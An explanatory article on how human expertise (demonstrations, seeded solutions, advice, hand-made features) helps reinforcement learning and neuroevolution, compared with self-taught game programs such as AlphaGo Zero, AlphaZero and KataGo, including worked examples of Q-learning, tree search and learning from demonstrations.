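# Building on human expertise in reinforcement learning and evolution, compared with self-taught superhuman game agents

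## What does it mean to build on human expertise instead of learning from scratch?

Reinforcement learning and evolutionary computation are two families of methods for improving a computer program's performance at a task by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a score, and changes in whatever direction seems to raise the score. It can start from random behaviour, which researchers call learning from scratch, or from human knowledge, such as recordings of a person doing the task or a complete strategy that an expert wrote down. The famous successes of learning from scratch are chess and Go programs that became stronger than any human player mostly by playing against themselves. In medicine or public policy, though, experts often already have decent solutions, and discarding them seems wasteful.

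A recent textbook makes the case for keeping them. Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen wrote *Neuroevolution: Harnessing Creativity in AI Agent Design* for MIT Press. Miikkulainen (2025), in *neuroevolution book*, a mailing-list post from November of that year, announced the free online edition, with print to follow in 2026. "Neuroevolution" means using evolution to design neural networks. In the pre-publication draft of the sixth chapter, *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, Risi and colleagues grant that learning programs have passed human level in many games "without much human involvement". But people have significant expertise in many other fields, and building it into the learning, they argue, could help in three ways:

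1. It gives a better starting point. To test this, compare two learners early in training, or count how many trials each needs to reach a fixed score.
2. It leads to better final solutions. Here the comparison has to wait until both learners have stopped improving, or have at least used the same generous budget.
3. The results "may be easier and safer to deploy". No training score can settle this. Someone has to check whether people accept the result and what happens when they use it.

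Any of these can be true while the others are false. A better start may not lead to a better finish, though the draft treats the first as if it implied the second. If practice takes few resources, a learner that started at random can catch up, and one that started from a mediocre human solution might never get far from it.

The third claim combines two claims, one about ease of deployment and one about safety. Risi and colleagues give a reason to expect easier deployment. People are responsible for putting a strategy into practice, so they need confidence in it, and they may accept an improvement on a familiar solution more readily than an unexpected one. This explains why people might accept a policy, but familiarity doesn't determine whether a policy is harmful, so the safety claim requires separate evidence.

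### Trial and error on a cart

Cart-pole is an old exercise that works for both methods. In the standard software version, the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a pole stands on a free hinge attached to a cart on a frictionless track. At each step the program receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed, and it pushes the cart left or right. An attempt, or episode, ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from upright, when the cart reaches the edge of the display, or after 500 steps. Each step earns one point, so a perfect score is 500.

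In reinforcement learning, the four numbers are called the state, the push is the action, and the point is the reward. The policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action for each state, so the action at time t is a_t = π(s_t). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, treats this as the simplified case where the program, or agent, can observe everything relevant. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent's single objective is to get the largest total reward.

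This differs from supervised learning, which Barto also calls "learning with a teacher" in *Reinforcement Learning*. The teacher supplies the right answer for each example. Nobody tells the learner which way to push the cart, and if the pole falls at step 40, the mistake may have come at step 25.

Q-learning is one common way of sorting this out. Risi and colleagues explain it in *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning*, their twelfth chapter. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Each step brings a reward r and a new state s′, and the program corrects its estimate:

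Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The bracket contains the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. Suppose γ is 0.99. If the pole is about to fall whichever way the cart goes, the estimate settles at 1, for the last point. If the pole can stay up for hundreds of steps, the estimate climbs towards 100 (the sum 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …). A push that takes the cart from a steady state to one where the pole is bound to fall therefore ends up with an estimate of about 2, and over many episodes the low estimates spread back to the pushes that led there. Since the cart has a continuous range of states, no table could hold all the estimates, so in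 practice a neural network approximates them.

At first the estimates are arbitrary, so the pushes are effectively random. To improve, the program has to explore, which means trying actions that don't currently look best. Usually it picks an action at random with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. If it explores too little, it settles early on a poor strategy, and if it explores too much, it keeps knocking over a pole it could have balanced.

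Evolution scores each policy on its whole attempt, so it doesn't need to work out which push was the bad one. The worked example in *Introduction*, the textbook's opening chapter, begins with a population of 100 neural networks with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does. On the cart, each network would be a complete policy that takes in four numbers and outputs a push. Its fitness would be the number of steps for which the pole stays up. Selection keeps the best 20 networks. Crossover fills the 80 empty places by mixing weights from two or more of the survivors, mutation changes some weights at random, and the new population tries the cart again.

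Risi and colleagues say that reinforcement learning often needs fewer trials than evolution when reward arrives at every step, as it does here, while evolution can often cope better when reward is rare. For the question of human expertise, the starting point matters more. Q-learning begins with arbitrary estimates and evolution with random networks, but neither has to. Risi and colleagues note in their second chapter, *The Basics*, that the first population can come from a heuristic or from prior knowledge. Putting known solutions into it is called seeding.

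Unlike cart-pole, a game like Go needs an opponent. In self-play, the agent improves without human games by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent starts weak and gets stronger along with it. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, describes the field's history as a move from hand-made, game-specific rules towards methods that generate their own examples, ending with self-play.

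### What people can put in

People can contribute at nearly every point in this process.

| What people supply | On the cart | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or a simulator | The physics of cart and pole | The world in which the program practises |
| Reward | A point per step, perhaps more for a pole near vertical | What counts as success |
| Input features | Four numbers instead of a video image | What the program can observe |
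| Demonstrations | A recording of a person balancing the pole with two keys | The first policy, or its training data |
| Complete solutions | An engineer's working controller | The first policy or first population |
| Advice | "If the pole leans right, push right" | One part of a policy |
| Feedback during training | A person adjusts the reward, or picks the better of two attempts | The direction of learning while it runs |

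The simplest use of demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to copy the recorded actions. Given recorded pairs of states s_i and actions a_i, training adjusts the policy's weights to maximise the sum of log π(a_i | s_i), where π(a_i | s_i) is the probability the policy gives to action a_i in state s_i. This makes the policy likely to choose what the person chose. Reward plays no part, so a clone of a mediocre balancer will be roughly as mediocre until it is trained further by some other method.

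Complete solutions are harder to combine, because they come in many forms. One expert may have equations and another a flow chart, and crossover cannot mix the two. Distillation avoids this problem by training a neural network to reproduce another system's behaviour. The arithmetic can be the same as in cloning, but a recording covers only what happened, whereas a working system can be queried about any state, including ones a careful person would never get into. RHEA (Realizing Human Expertise through AI) distils experts' solutions into networks and evolves them. Risi and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which evolution produces readable rules that replicate a network's behaviour. That could help with the third claim, since people can inspect rules.

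Simulators are also a human contribution, though an easily overlooked one. A short program can simulate the whole cart-pole task, but a hospital cannot try out random treatments on its patients, and nobody can simulate biology or society in enough detail to test treatments that way instead. The hospital may have records of patients, treatments and recoveries, which it can use to train a surrogate model, a learned predictor that scores candidate policies in place of the real world. Risi and colleagues state that such a model captures statistical correlations and does not simulate the underlying processes. A policy scored this way can evolve from random networks, with no expert's strategy in the population, and still depend on records of what doctors chose to do. A surrogate can also be trained without records of human decisions. Francon and colleagues (2020) trained one on cart-pole while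 evolving policies against it from a random start, and their method learned faster than direct evolution and two standard reinforcement learning methods.

Advice and feedback are easiest to see in NERO, a video game in which the player trains a team of simulated robots for battle as their networks evolve. The player moves sliders that set the rewards, such as those for approaching an enemy or not getting hit, and makes the arena harder as the robots improve, a practice called shaping. In 2006 Yong, Stanley, Miikkulainen and Karpov added a way for the player to give advice by writing a rule, such as to move forward and turn right if there is a wall some distance ahead. Software turns the rule into a small piece of network, with the conditions as inputs and the recommended movement as outputs, and adds it to every network in the population. Evolution can then keep, alter or ruin the piece.

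Risi and colleagues recount an experiment in *Interactive Neuroevolution*, chapter 8, in which robots had to get round a wall to reach a flag. Robots advised to go round the right side learned faster than those without advice. When the flag moved to the left, the advised robots adapted very quickly, because evolution could keep the structure and change only its outputs. After the flag moved again, advice made no difference. These results support the claim about starting points but don't support the claim about final solutions, though the advice did not hold the robots back.

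Karpov, Valsalam and Miikkulainen (2011) compared several kinds of human input on three NERO tasks. Sixteen people each wrote a full script for the robots' behaviour and also used one other method, with a 30-minute limit. Plain evolution from scratch did better than the scripts, but on each task at least one form of human guidance did better than plain evolution. Demonstrations helped with going round a wall, advice with catching a moving target, and shaping with following a series of waypoints. This is encouraging, but only a handful of people can have used each form of guidance on each task, and picking the best of three methods after the fact makes the comparison lenient. The study also measured time to a successful solution, so the evidence again concerns speed. It seems at least as interesting that people could help the robots learn but could not easily script the whole behaviour themselves.

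### Self-taught is a matter of degree

An agent that learns cart-pole without human demonstrations, solutions, advice or feedback still depends on many human choices. People wrote the physics, set the reward at one point per step, limited the agent to two actions, and chose the four numbers it observes, which are about what a control engineer would ask for. Even AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned without any human games, began with the rules of Go and a search procedure that people had designed.

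Information about what a task is differs from information about how to do it well. The rules of Go contain no information about which moves are good, and a reward for winning contains very little. But the two kinds of information can be hard to separate. In pole balancing, extra points for keeping the pole near vertical already hint at technique, as do well-chosen input features. Training is usually called "from scratch" if it begins from random behaviour and uses no human examples or solutions. This convention is reasonable as long as nobody takes "from scratch" to mean "without human knowledge".

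The design of the network is also a human input, and it can hurt performance. Whiteson (2006) ran Q-learning with a hand-designed network on two tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and scheduling jobs on a server. It learned quickly at first and then levelled off, while methods that evolved the network's structure kept improving, so early performance can be a misleading guide to the final result. When Q-learning started from one of the best evolved networks instead, it matched the strongest method in the comparison, which suggests that the hand-designed network had been limiting it.

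### What "superhuman" measures

Superhuman here means stronger than the best people at the measured task, based on Plaat's question of how programs reach "a level of play stronger than the strongest humans". DeepMind's AlphaGo became the standard example when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. It beat the champion Ke Jie the following year.

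The definition leaves out how much practice a program needs to reach that level. Reinforcement learning typically needs many trials, while people can do reasonably well at many tasks after very little practice. A match result does not show this difference. It also does not show how well the program would do with a human partner instead of an opponent, or under slightly different rules.

Winning the most games or beating a champion does not guarantee that a program can beat everyone. In 2011, students on an online AI course entered 156 NERO teams in a tournament where every team played every other. The best team won 137 times and the next best 130, but among the top teams there were circles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Results depend on the particular opponents, and a weaker player with the right style may still win.

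Many of the problems where experts have the most to offer are not games that can be won. A treatment policy that outscores every doctor's on a surrogate model is superhuman at achieving good predicted outcomes, but this does not show that it would achieve better outcomes for real patients.

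## How did game programs become superhuman with almost no human examples?

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 learned from human games first. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo made the search manageable with two kinds of neural network. A policy network picks out promising moves, and a value network estimates who is winning, so the search doesn't have to play every line to the end.

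The team first trained the policy network by behavioural cloning, using 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, to predict the move the human player had chosen. It was right 57.0% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to play the moves from games it won. This copy beat the original network in more than 80% of their games.

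Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when its search used the policy network that had only imitated people than when it used the stronger one trained by reinforcement learning. They suspect that people consider a varied set of good moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one, which leaves the search less to choose from. Human games therefore helped the finished program as well as its early training. But when the value network was trained on human games, it memorised their results and did badly on new positions, so the team trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

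Self-play was already an old idea. In the early 1990s, TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro trained by self-play at IBM, lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by a single point, according to *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019). But TD-Gammon and most of its successors relied on input features that people had designed. In 2017 DeepMind dropped both the human games and the hand-made features from its Go program.

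### One cycle of AlphaGo Zero

The new program, AlphaGo Zero, has a single network with adjustable weights θ. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, write it as

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The input s shows the positions of both players' stones now and at the seven previous steps, and whose turn it is. The output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The output v is a number between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that estimates the result for the player to move. Training starts from random weights, so at first both outputs are meaningless.

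Before each move, the program improves on p by tree search. It runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a path of moves, choosing at every step the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + k P(s, a) √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried move a in position s, and the sum runs over all the moves b in that position. P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move. Q(s, a) is the average of the estimates v from the positions the search has reached through the move, and k is a constant that controls how much the search explores. Suppose k is 1 and the search has made 100 visits to the moves in some position. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 60 visits and an average value of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/61, or about 0.18. Move B has a probability of only 0.1, but it has 4 visits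 and an average value of 0.15, so it scores 0.15 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.35. The next simulation therefore tries B. If the positions beyond B turn out to be bad, its average falls and the search goes back to A.

When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program stores the new probabilities and uses the new v to update the averages of all the moves on the path. After 1,600 simulations, it converts the visit counts into a second set of probabilities, π. These usually favour much stronger moves than p does, because p comes from a single evaluation of the position and π from examining many continuations.

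The program plays both sides of the game, choosing its moves according to π. At the end the rules determine the winner, and every position from the game goes into storage with its π and with the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. If v was 0.2 and the player lost, the penalty is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term is the negative sum, over all the moves, of the search's probability times the logarithm of the network's probability. A move with a search probability of 0.7 and a network probability of only 0.1 contributes about 1.61, and raising the network's probability to 0.7 would cut that to 0.25. The third term grows with the size of the weights, which discourages the network from memorising individual games,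 and the small constant c keeps this term minor.

The second term is the behavioural cloning objective, except that the network copies the result of its own search instead of a person's moves. The retrained network makes the next search stronger, which then supplies better targets. To keep play from getting worse, a new network took over generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one.

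Training can work from a random start because the results of the games are real from the beginning, even while the search is averaging meaningless numbers. The network presumably learns first to judge positions near the end, where one side is plainly ahead, and the search then uses those judgements a few moves earlier. The games loosely fit this explanation. After 3 hours the program was greedily capturing stones like a beginner, and after 19 hours it showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that people teach to novices, surprisingly late.

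### Human games compared with self-play

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS. They used the loss formula above, with π set to 1 for the move the person played. The comparison is very direct because mainly the source of the targets changed. Both networks had 20 blocks of layers and trained for about three days, during which the self-taught program played 4.9 million games. Fitting its network took 64 graphics processors (GPUs), in addition to the machines that played the games.

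The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves. It got 60.4% right on unseen KGS games and 54.3% on a separate set of professional games, where the self-taught network got 49.0% right. It also played better at first, but within 24 hours the self-taught network was beating it. A larger self-taught network that trained for 40 days still predicted only 51.3% of the professional moves, although it was far stronger than any professional. Past a certain point, accuracy at predicting expert moves is evidently a poor guide to playing strength.

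Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won professional games, but their table shows it had a larger error than the self-taught network (0.207 compared with 0.177). The larger error may be partly because they gave the outcome-prediction term a hundredth of its usual weight when training on human games, to stop the network from memorising results.

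Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who was not involved, said in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* that with imitation "the best you can do is learn to imitate humans". That fairly describes this experiment, in which the human-trained network learned mostly from amateurs and had no chance to improve by playing, but it fits the original AlphaGo less well, since that program imitated people first and then surpassed them. The experiment shows that self-play beats imitation alone. It leaves open whether a program that starts with imitation and continues with self-play ends up worse than one that starts with random play.

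The matches between versions of AlphaGo are also relevant to this question, but they are harder to interpret. The Elo ratings below come from a tournament with five seconds per move. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time.

| Version | Use of human games | Processors when playing | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015) | Trained on them first | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
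| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | Trained on them first | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (won 60–0 online against top professionals in 2017) | Trained on them first | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks, 40 days of training | None | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

In the best-known result, the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, with 20 blocks and three days of training, beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. They played under the conditions of the Seoul match, with two hours each. AlphaGo Zero used 4 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it after 36 hours of training.

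But AlphaGo Lee also used an older network design. When Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same set of self-play games, a newer type of layer raised the rating by over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Much of the 100–0 margin may therefore come from better engineering, and the score is weak evidence about the value of human games.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. The 40-block AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11. That result is consistent with a human start holding a program back, but Master also kept the older program's hand-made features and its rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end to help judge a position. A single match can't separate the effects of these three differences.

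In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The experiments are compatible with that explanation, but they show only that human games were not necessary for superhuman play and that a network that only imitated them did not reach it.

### The same method in chess and shogi

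AlphaZero followed within two months and applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. People had been writing superhuman chess programs for two decades by then, so chess tested the method against highly refined human knowledge. AlphaZero's opponent was Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, which evaluates positions using features and weights that strong players and programmers had refined over many years.

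*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports the full evaluation of AlphaZero. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 champion program, and 61% of its Go games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. It overtook Elmo after 2 hours of training and Stockfish after 4, but needed 30 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, so its network was evidently much better at choosing which lines to examine.

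Those few hours of training are misleading without the hardware figures, because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs just to generate the self-play games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the first version of the work, reports 44 million training games for chess and 24 million for shogi. In the chess match, Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores and AlphaZero on 44 cores plus 4 TPUs, and there is no exact way to equalise the two. But AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and when Stockfish had a strong library of opening moves, so the result probably didn't depend on match conditions.

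### What people still supplied

The AlphaGo Zero team published a list of the Go knowledge in their program. The program had the exact rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game, and its search used them as a perfect simulator. The network's input had the shape of the board. Because a Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected, the program turned each training position into eight. The designers also chose tree search, the type of network, and the reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

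In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the New York University psychologist Marcus (2018) argues that a program with this much built in is not a blank slate. He treats what any mind or machine can do as the product of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. AlphaGo Zero's programmers built in tree search and a convolutional network, which recognises a pattern of stones wherever it appears on the board. The programmers, who included Fan Hui, also knew Go well. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games was closer to a blank slate, since it worked from the screen, the score and the joystick moves, without rules or tree search. Marcus assumes that the Atari program would have failed at Go and concludes that AlphaGo Zero owes part of its success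 to the extra structure.

Nobody had published that test, but other evidence supports the conclusion. Silver and colleagues entered the 40-day network in their tournament without any search, so it played its most probable move. Its rating dropped from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan. Search had also supplied every move target in its training. Search, a procedure that people designed, was therefore essential to both the learning and the play.

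Silver and colleagues would reply that none of this is strategy. "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" openly lists the rules and symmetries as the items one would have to replace for another game, and states that nothing else was specific to Go. The search even allowed moves that fill in a player's own safe territory, which are nearly always terrible and which all previous programs had ruled out. AlphaZero strengthens their case, because it did not use rotations and reflections, and it used the same search and type of network for Go, chess and shogi, with almost no tuning for each. The method worked in chess even though, as Silver and colleagues point out, convolutional networks suit Go particularly well and chess rather less, because a pawn's possible moves depend on where it stands and a queen can cross the whole board in one turn.

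So the program was not a blank slate, though nobody told it how to play well. Marcus's argument matters most for how far the success generalises. If the success depended largely on tree search and exact rules, it is weak evidence about tasks where nobody can supply them. Marcus expected the method to suit other two-player games with fixed rules and no hidden information, and to become less effective the more a task differs from them.

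### Cheaper learning with some Go knowledge

KataGo, an open-source Go program, put a little human Go knowledge back into self-play training. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) still started the program from random play and used no human games. It trained for 19 days on at most 28 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, had taken about 74 GPU-years, and KataGo beat it in 239 of 400 games when both searched the same number of positions. KataGo became the strongest publicly available Go program, which is why *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) targeted it.

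Two of Wu's changes draw on knowledge of Go. The first trains KataGo's network to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board, as well as who will win. AlphaZero learns only who won, which is a noisy signal for a game of perhaps 200 moves. If a game was lost because of a misjudged corner, the ownership errors are concentrated in that corner, so training can correct that misjudgment sooner. The second change adds hand-made input features, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones and whether an opponent can capture the group in a ladder, a tactic AlphaGo Zero was slow to discover.

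Wu removed one change at a time in training runs of about two days and calculated how much longer the program would need to reach the same strength without it.

| Change | Specific to Go? | Extra training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and score | Yes | 1.65 times as long |
| Go features and two small endgame shortcuts | Yes | 1.55 times |
| Network layers that summarise the whole board | No | 1.60 times |
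| Mixing quick and thorough searches | No | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then discarding the bad ones | No | 1.25 times |

When their individual savings are multiplied, the two Go-specific changes cut training compute by a factor of about 2.6 and the four general ones by about 3.6. These figures are rough because multiplying assumes that the changes don't overlap, but better general methods seem to have mattered somewhat more than knowledge of Go. One of the general methods is mixing thorough and quick searches. A program needs many finished games to learn to forecast winners and thorough searches to learn good moves, but searching thoroughly on every turn of many games takes a lot of compute. KataGo therefore searches thoroughly on a quarter of its turns, plays the rest quickly, and learns moves only from the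 thorough searches.

A 2.6-fold saving is large for adding a few features and some extra targets. It also lasted well beyond the beginner stage, since even these short runs reached about the strength of a human professional. This supports the claim that human expertise gives learning a better start, though the expertise here consisted of hints about what to notice, not examples of good play. The runs stopped too early to tell whether the final level would have differed.

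Wu varied the board size and some of the rules while training KataGo, and a single network learned to handle all of them. This result also answers Marcus's concern that such a program might have to start again from nothing to play on a board of another size.

### The conditions that made it work

In 2018 Andrey Kurenkov, then a graduate student at Stanford, called Go "the hardest easy problem" in *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, published in The Gradient. Nothing in Go is random, both players see the whole board, and simulating and scoring a game takes very little computation. Go is hard only because there are so many possible moves.

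Not all of these properties turned out to be necessary. Dota 2 is a video game between teams of five in which players act continuously and cannot see everything. Canaan and colleagues report that a team of OpenAI agents trained by self-play beat the world champions in April 2019. The Gradient reports that training an earlier version took thousands of years' worth of play, on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores. Self-play still worked with hidden information, but it needed more computation. Four other conditions held in both Dota 2 and Go, and they seem closer to essential.

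Someone has to be able to write down the game's exact rules. AlphaGo Zero's search looks many moves ahead, and its results are reliable because the simulated board behaves like the real one. An agent that never looks ahead can learn without being given the rules, but the simulator it practises in still has to follow them, or the agent will learn to play a different game from the intended one.

Trials must be quick and harmless. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It played many of the early games badly, but this did no harm because it was only playing itself.

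The score has to be unambiguous, which took some care even in Go. The usual human rules leave the score unclear if a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so DeepMind trained with the Tromp-Taylor rules, a stricter version that a program can apply to any final position. After that, no one had to judge whether a move was good. Most public policy questions have no such score, because people disagree about how much of one benefit to give up for another.

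Finally, the learner needs an opponent at the right level. If AlphaGo Zero had started by playing Lee Sedol, it would have lost every game. With the result z always −1, the network would have learned to expect defeat without learning which moves were less bad than others. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half the time at every stage of training, so the results continue to provide information about which positions are better. The copy can also play millions of games, which no human teacher could do.

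## How does human play help a reinforcement learner, and by how much?

A Go program that plays against itself gets a win or a loss at the end of every game, even when both sides move at random. In many other tasks, a learner that acts at random gets no reward. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and gives a reward only at the end. A learner that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. Until the first success, every attempt scores zero, so the learner can't tell which attempts were better.

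Now suppose the learner first copies recordings of a person and picks the right option 95% of the time at each step. It succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so reinforcement learning has successes to compare with failures. If practice then raises the accuracy of each choice to 99%, success rises to 82%. Even a copy that is right only 70% of the time succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, which is more than 800 times as often as random choice.

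Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring a pyramid, works much like this. To reach the first key, the player has to get down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb a third ladder. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random actions earn a reward there about once in half a million steps.

### Why copies fail on long tasks

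By the same arithmetic, a policy that copies human play succeeds less often as the task gets longer. If it makes each choice correctly 95% of the time, it completes a task of 100 choices only 0.6% of the time.

That calculation treats the mistakes as independent, but in practice one mistake usually makes the next more likely. A careful person balancing a pole on a cart keeps the pole close to upright, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from an eight-degree lean. If the clone pushes late and the pole leans that far, the clone has little to copy, and its next push is also more likely to be wrong.

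Suppose the clone has a small probability ε of making its first mistake at each step of a T-step task, and never recovers from it. A mistake at step t spoils the remaining T − t steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is about εT²/2, as long as mistakes are rare. Doubling the length of the task therefore roughly quadruples the number of spoiled steps. If the clone could recover from each mistake immediately, the expected number would be εT, and doubling the length of the task would only double it.

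One remedy is DAgger, in which the clone acts and the expert says what to do in the states it reaches. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* that this requires an expert who is available throughout training, and that the clone can't learn to do better than the expert because it never uses the reward. In reinforcement learning, the clone instead practises, reaches bad states, and learns from the reward which actions get it out of them.

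### What the recordings need to cover

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, worked out what recordings have to contain for a learner that combines them with its own experience. The recordings must cover what some good policy does. The states which that policy visits, and the actions it takes there, have to appear in the data reasonably often. A simple way to measure this is the ratio

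C = max over s, a of d^π(s, a) / ν(s, a)

Here d^π(s, a) is how often the good policy π reaches state s and takes action a at a given step of the task, and ν(s, a) is how often that state and action appear in the recordings at the same step. In the 20-choice task, flawless recordings give a C of 1. Recordings of someone who is right 95% of the time contain the whole correct sequence in 36% of attempts, which gives a C of about 2.8. For recordings of random play, C is about a million. If an action that the good policy needs never appears in the recordings, C is infinite. Song and colleagues prove their guarantee with a less demanding measure than C, so a small C is enough for the guarantee to hold, and the number of samples it requires grows at most in proportion to C.

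This condition doesn't require the recordings to show good play. Song and colleagues tested their method on a simulated lock with 100 steps and ten possible actions at each, where one wrong action ruins the attempt. One of their two datasets contained the states that a perfect policy visits, paired with random actions. Its C is only about 10, because the right action appears a tenth of the time in each of those states. A policy cloned from this data acts at random and has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of opening the lock. The hybrid learner, Hy-Q, opened it reliably with 500,000 recorded samples and at most 25 million new ones. The best method without recordings needed 5 to 10 times as many new samples.

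Recordings alone may not be enough. Suppose a learner can go left to room B, where either of two actions earns a point, or right to room C, where only one of them does. The recordings come from a player who always went left. They cover a perfect policy, but a learner trained only on them might go to room C, with no data on which action earns the point there. If it could gather new experience, it would sometimes fail in room C and correct its estimates.

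That is also the core of the proof. If the learner's value estimates are accurate wherever its current policy takes it, that policy is at least as good as any policy the recordings cover. Otherwise, the policy leads somewhere the estimates are wrong, and the learner gains new data. The proof assumes that the network can represent the right values and that the environment has a fairly simple hidden structure. It guarantees only that the learner can match the best policy in the data, so it supports the claim about better starts more directly than the claim about better final solutions.

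It was less clear whether recordings reduce the number of samples needed in principle, and not just the amount of computation. Song and colleagues cite an earlier proof that they don't reduce it in small problems whose states fit in a table. But *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) later proved that combining recorded and fresh data can have a statistical advantage in these problems.

### Cloning first and practising afterwards

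The first AlphaGo started from a clone and continued with reinforcement learning, but this approach can fail. Many reinforcement learning programs use two networks, a policy that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Training moves the policy towards actions with high estimates from the critic. Cloning produces a decent policy but no critic, and a critic needs training on bad actions as well as good ones to tell them apart.

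In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to a medium level and then continued training it with a new critic that had random weights. Performance fell because the new critic's ratings were arbitrary, and training on them moved the policy away from the behaviour it had already learned. Methods that adjust the policy directly from the results of whole attempts have less of this problem, which may be part of why continuing to train an existing policy worked for AlphaGo.

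The learner may also gradually forget the demonstrations, because its own experience makes up more and more of the training data as it practises. Song and colleagues therefore keep a fixed, substantial share of recorded samples in every update.

### Keeping the demonstrations in the training data

Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, or DQfD, also keeps the recordings permanently. Its network estimates Q(s, a), as in ordinary Q-learning. It trains on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates before it plays at all, and then on a mixture of demonstrations and its own play. On the demonstrations, Hester and colleagues add an extra term to the usual Q-learning loss:

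J_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the action the person took, and l is a margin of 0.8 for every other action and 0 for a_E. Suppose the network rates the person's action at 5.0 and another action at 4.9. Adding the margin raises the other action to 5.7, so the penalty is 5.7 − 5.0 = 0.7. The penalty disappears once the person's action is rated at least 0.8 above every other action.

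This term matters because the recordings show only what the person did. The network's values for the other actions are guesses, and some will be too high. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over the actions, so it would pick the most overestimated value and pass it back to earlier states. When Hester and colleagues removed the term, the program started much worse and improved more slowly.

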